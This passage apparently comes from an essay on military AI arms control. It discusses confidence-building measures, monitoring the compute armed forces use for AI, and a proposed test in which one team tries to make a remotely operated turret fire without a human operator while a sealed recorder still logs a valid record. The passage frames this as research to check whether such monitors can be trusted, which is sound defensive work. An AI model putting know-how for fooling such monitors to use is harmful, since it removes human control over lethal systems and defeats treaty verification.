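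Full AI arms control may not be feasible yet. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and governments that can't agree to keep counting warheads are unlikely to let each other inspect neural networks. In the meantime, confidence-building measures can reduce risk through openness and cooperation without binding anyone to a limit.

Their most concrete idea is to monitor the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. Computing power is easier to measure than a model's goals, and they suggest, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that it may be a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally. Monitoring might help with the large planning models at the top of a system like Fury. It would work poorly for the software that aims a rifle, because a detector that finds people in a camera image can be small enough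 to train on a few ordinary graphics cards.

Researchers could start with a narrow test of a sealed recorder on a single remotely operated gun turret. One team would build the recorder, and a second team, with full access to the turret, would try to make the turret fire without a human operator while the recorder still produced a valid record. If the second team kept succeeding, diplomats would know not to base a treaty on such recorders. If it needed weeks of work and new parts for every turret, sealed records might be good enough to expose cheating across a whole army.
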